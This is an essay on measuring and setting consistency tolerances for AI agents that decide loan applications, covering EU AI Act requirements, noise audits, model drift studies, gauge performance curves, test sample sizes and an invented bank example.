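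In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe a panel at a global bank that scored ten agent platforms on nine abilities, based on vendors' demonstrations. The nine scores rose and fell together so closely that they seemed to reflect the panel's overall impression of each demonstration. Ali and colleagues now propose a minimum level of reliability as a pass/fail condition, with repeated runs, confidence intervals and a retest after every version change. They leave similar gaps, specifying neither the minimum nor the number of runs.

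European law is no more precise. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no number.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that systems for judging individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, and that the Act neither defines consistent performance nor explains how to measure it. They suggest it could mean that a measure such as accuracy should vary little over time. An agent could meet that standard even if its decisions on individual files changed from run to run, as long as its average accuracy stayed the same.

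The Act calls on the Commission to encourage better measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology authorities and others. There is still time for this, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for credit systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives that date for systems that control access to essential services.

### The cost of a changed decision

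A bank can base its tolerance on what a wrong decision costs. Suppose that only one decision on a loan application is right and that the agent usually reaches it. If q is the share of runs that end in the less common decision, the agent is wrong with probability q. Assuming that a human reviewer would get the file right, a review is worth paying for when

q × (cost of a wrong decision) > cost of a review

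If a review costs $30 and a wrong decision costs $600, the review pays for itself when the chance of a wrong decision is above 5%. If the agent decides a file one way in 95% of runs and the other way in 5%, two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time, so 9.5% would be the tolerance for disagreement on files that no person checks.

The $600 is hard to estimate because a wrong approval may lose the bank most of the loan, while a wrong denial loses only the profit. The cost also depends on how close the file is to the bank's limit. If the bank denies applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, someone at 39.9% is about as likely to repay as someone at 40.1%. The bank loses almost nothing by deciding either case wrongly, yet runs are most likely to disagree on these files.

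A tolerance based only on credit losses would allow the most inconsistency near the limit. But it is serious for an applicant to be denied when another run would have approved the application. The bank should therefore also include the cost of complaints, corrections and unequal treatment, even though those are harder to price.

### The consistency of the people now deciding

The bank could also require the agent to be at least as consistent as the staff it replaces. To apply this standard, it needs a *noise audit*, in which several employees independently judge the same files. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the method in their book *Noise*.

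In 2015, Kahneman asked 48 underwriters at a large insurance company to price the same series of realistic cases, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. His measure of their disagreement takes two underwriters at random and divides the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, as he explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). If one asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750, the result is 55%.

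strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference in the audit was 55%, and that it was 43% for claims adjusters deciding payouts. In a survey for the book, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10% when asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments.

Kahneman and his coauthors presented the 55% figure as a failure, so an agent could easily beat it and still be unacceptable. The figure also concerns prices, so it doesn't convert directly into a disagreement rate for approvals and denials. To get that rate, the bank would have to audit its own loan officers. If 20 of them judged the same file, their decisions would form 190 pairs, and the share of pairs that differ could be compared directly with the agent's disagreement rate.

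The comparison is still inexact because a noise audit measures reproducibility, the variation between different people. A bank that sends every application to one agent with one prompt removes that variation and leaves only the differences between runs. However, if the agent is too strict, it affects every applicant rather than just one loan officer's customers. Human consistency is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement.

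### What the platform can achieve

The bank could also ask for the best consistency current systems can deliver. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models 16 times on each of three financial tasks. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always returned identical text. GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time, although with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the small models suit all regulated tasks and that the large one does not comply.

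Requiring identical text is stricter than a loan decision needs. For financial figures, Khatchadourian and Franco allow a difference of 5%, in line with auditing practice. That tolerance would be too lenient for a decision with a fixed limit. If the limit is a debt ratio of 40%, and one run calculates 39% and another 40.9%, the figures differ by less than 5% but lead to opposite decisions.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, compared decisions instead of text. The study used 32 constructed cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios, and counted how many runs matched the most common decision on each case:

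| Model and settings | Runs that matched |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B on Han's own computer, temperature zero | 320 of 320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted, temperature zero | 319 of 320 |
| Claude Opus 5, hosted, default settings | 959 of 960 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no temperature or random seed set | 83% |
| The same model as a chain of ten agents | 74% |

In the one run of Opus 5 that differed, the model referred a clear credit approval to a person because of a single late payment. Han presents this as proof that a hosted model can deviate, not as an estimate of how often.

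A platform can also be repeatable for the wrong reasons. At temperature zero, the single Llama agent and the ten-agent chain each repeated all its usual decisions, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. In another experiment, which did not fix the temperature, the share of matching runs rose from 75% with five agents to 87.5% with 40. The 40-agent system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that a single agent had cleared.

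Platform results can show that a tolerance is unrealistic, but not that it is good enough for borrowers. Zhu and Zhang, for example, found that none of their hosted models could meet the threshold they had set. If the best available agent is still too inconsistent given the consequences of a wrong decision, the bank should change the process, for example by sending some files to a person, instead of relaxing the tolerance.

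### The chance of approval near a limit

A single tolerance would hide the difference between easy and borderline files. Factories address this problem with an *attribute gauge study*, which tests gauges that only accept or reject parts. Unlike attribute agreement analysis, it uses parts whose true sizes are known. Minitab's *Data requirements for the AIAG method for an attribute gage study* requires at least eight parts of roughly evenly spaced sizes, with 20 measurements of each.

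Engineers then plot the share of acceptances against the true size, which gives an S-shaped line called the *gauge performance curve*. The *transition point* is the size at which the gauge accepts half the time. *Attribute Gage Uncertainty* explains that fitting a curve to the results gives both this point and the gauge's repeatability as a standard deviation.

In the data from Minitab's *Attribute Gage Study (Analytic Method) for Compare Attribute To Continuous Measurements*, the lower limit is −0.020. The gauge accepted a part at −0.030 in 8 of 20 trials and one at −0.025 in 12. Its transition point is therefore about −0.0275, so it often accepts parts slightly outside the limit.

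The same test works for a loan agent if its decision depends on a known quantity, such as the 40% limit on debt payments. If the ratio were already in the file, a line of ordinary code could apply the limit. An agent is useful when it has to work out the ratio from payslips and bank statements, for example by deciding whether overtime counts as income. Experts would first agree on the correct ratio for each test file. A common choice for the curve is the logistic function:

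chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^((x − t)/s))

Here x is the correct debt ratio, t is the transition point and s is the *scale*, which sets how gradually approvals turn into denials. With t at 40% and a scale of one percentage point, the curve gives:

| Debt ratio | Chance of approval | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 98% | 4% |
| 37% | 95% | 9% |
| 38% | 88% | 21% |
| 39% | 73% | 39% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
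| 41% | 27% | 39% |
| 42% | 12% | 21% |
| 43% | 5% | 9% |
| 44% | 2% | 4% |

Runs split 95 to 5 when the ratio is 2.9 points (s × ln 19) from the transition point, and more evenly when it is closer. A logistic distribution has a standard deviation of πs/√3, so the agent's decisions vary as if it read each ratio with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.8 points.

The bank can therefore set a *guard band* from 37% to 43% and send every file inside it to a person. If the transition point is not at 40%, the band also has to cover the gap between the two. The bank could also detect an agent that gives every file the same answer, because its curve would be flat.

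If the test files come from different applicants, other details, such as job history, may shift the transition point from one file to the next. The combined curve would then be flatter than any single applicant's curve, and the agent would look less repeatable than it is. The bank can avoid this by making several versions of one application that differ only in the existing debt payments.

### How many identical runs are enough

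The rule of three, which limits a defect rate after a test without defects, also applies to identical runs on one file. It is only approximate when there are few runs. The exact 95% limit after n identical runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Identical runs on one file | Less common decision could still have a probability of |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Khatchadourian and Franco got 16 identical outputs, but the output could still differ in up to 17% of runs. Han ran each of 32 cases 30 times on Opus 5, so even a case with no deviations could have an undetected deviation rate of nearly 10%. Floors of zero, such as "no invented facts", have the same problem because no number of clean runs can confirm a rate of zero. A bank should therefore state the rate that its test would have detected.

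Testing every file 299 times would be impractical, but the bank can pool files of the same kind. If it runs 300 randomly chosen files twice each and finds no disagreements, the average disagreement rate for such files is probably below 1%. The bank still learns little about any particular file, since the agent's decisions might split evenly on one file in 100 and never change on the rest.

Pooling also requires enough different files. Twenty runs on each of 15 files make 300 runs, but a type of application that makes up 18% of the bank's business could be missing from the 15 by chance.

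### An invented loan agent, from design to verdict

The following example combines these steps. The bank, the agent and all the results are invented.

The bank uses the costs above, $30 for a review and $600 for a decision on the wrong side of its limit, so it tolerates a 95-to-5 split on files that no person checks. It expects easy files to do much better. Before testing, it divides the files into three classes and sets a limit for each:

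| Class | Distance from the 40% limit | Test files | Largest disagreement rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | More than 6 points | 300 past applications | 2% on average |
| Near | 4 to 6 points | 24 versions of four applications | 9.5% at any ratio |
| Borderline | Less than 4 points | 28 versions of the same four | No limit, because a person decides |

The bank plans to use one prompt, and it writes three rewordings to find out how a routine edit might affect the agent's decisions. It runs each clear file twice with the planned prompt and once with each rewording. The other files have ratios from 34% to 46% in steps of one percentage point, and the bank runs each of them 20 times with the planned prompt and five times with each rewording. The total is 3,320 runs.

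The bank will accept at most one disagreement between repeated runs on the 300 clear files. Before adopting this rule, it checks the rule's operating characteristic. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 0.1% would pass 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass less than 2% of the time.

The repeated runs agree on all 300 clear files. None of the rewordings changes more than one of these decisions either. The near and borderline files give the following curves:

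| Prompt | Transition point | Scale | Highest disagreement rate on near files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned prompt | 40.0% | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| Shorter instructions | 40.2% | 1.0 | 4.3% |
| Steps in a different order | 39.9% | 0.9 | 2.6% |
| Added sentence: "Act as a prudent lender" | 38.6% | 1.0 | 12.9% |

The agent passes with the planned prompt but would fail with the added sentence, which effectively lowers the bank's limit by 1.4 points. This shift did not show up in the clear files because they are too far from the limit.

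The bank then uses the estimates for the planned prompt to set the guard band. Their 95% margins of error are about 0.2 points for the transition point and 0.12 for the scale, assuming the four applications share one curve. Even if both estimates are off by that much in the unfavorable direction, runs split 95 to 5 at about 3.5 points from the limit. The bank therefore approves the agent with the planned prompt and sends files between 36.5% and 43.5% to a person.

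If the files in this band are evenly spread, the agent alone would put about 19% of them on the wrong side of the limit. For 1,000 such files, these errors would cost about $114,000, and reviewing the files would cost $30,000. But the noise audits suggest the reviewers will disagree with each other too. If they are wrong on more than about 14% of these files, the review costs more than it saves. The bank should audit its reviewers on the same borderline files. A written rule about overtime may help them as much as it helps the agent.

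### What majority voting fixes

The bank could reduce the number of reviews by running the agent several times on each file and taking the majority decision. With independent runs and a scale of one point, the distance at which the final decision splits 95 to 5 shrinks:

| Runs in each vote | Distance from the transition point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 15 | 0.8 points |

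A majority vote over five runs would roughly halve the guard band, before any allowance for uncertainty. At the transition point, both outcomes remain equally likely however many runs are used.

Voting doesn't correct a transition point that is in the wrong place. An applicant at 39.5% is within the bank's limit, but with the "prudent lender" sentence, a single run would deny the loan 71% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs would raise that to 85%, making the decisions more repeatable but less accurate.

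### Retesting after a change

A new model version can move the transition point without any change to the prompt. Han ran the 32 financial cases on four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The second release reached the same usual decision as the first on every case, but agreement later fell to 29 of 32. All the changed decisions became more cautious, for example from "buy" to "hold". The cases that changed in the third release were different from those that changed in the fourth, so individual decisions changed even while the agreement rate stayed steady.

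The invented bank could detect small changes most easily by retesting its borderline files. If an update moved the transition point from 40% to 41%, the chance of approval at 40% would rise from 50% to 73%, while results for the clear files would hardly change. Running the 52 near and borderline files five times each would take 260 runs and give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.7 percentage points. Running each clear file once would also check for larger failures, such as a new model that misreads a type of payslip. The bank should repeat the full study if either check fails or if it changes the prompt or tools.

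Even a full retest can't recreate an old decision. In another of Han's experiments, a routine update to a credit model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the original denial. The bank therefore needs to save the documents, calculated ratio, model version and agent's reasons when it makes each decision, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model by the time a customer complains.
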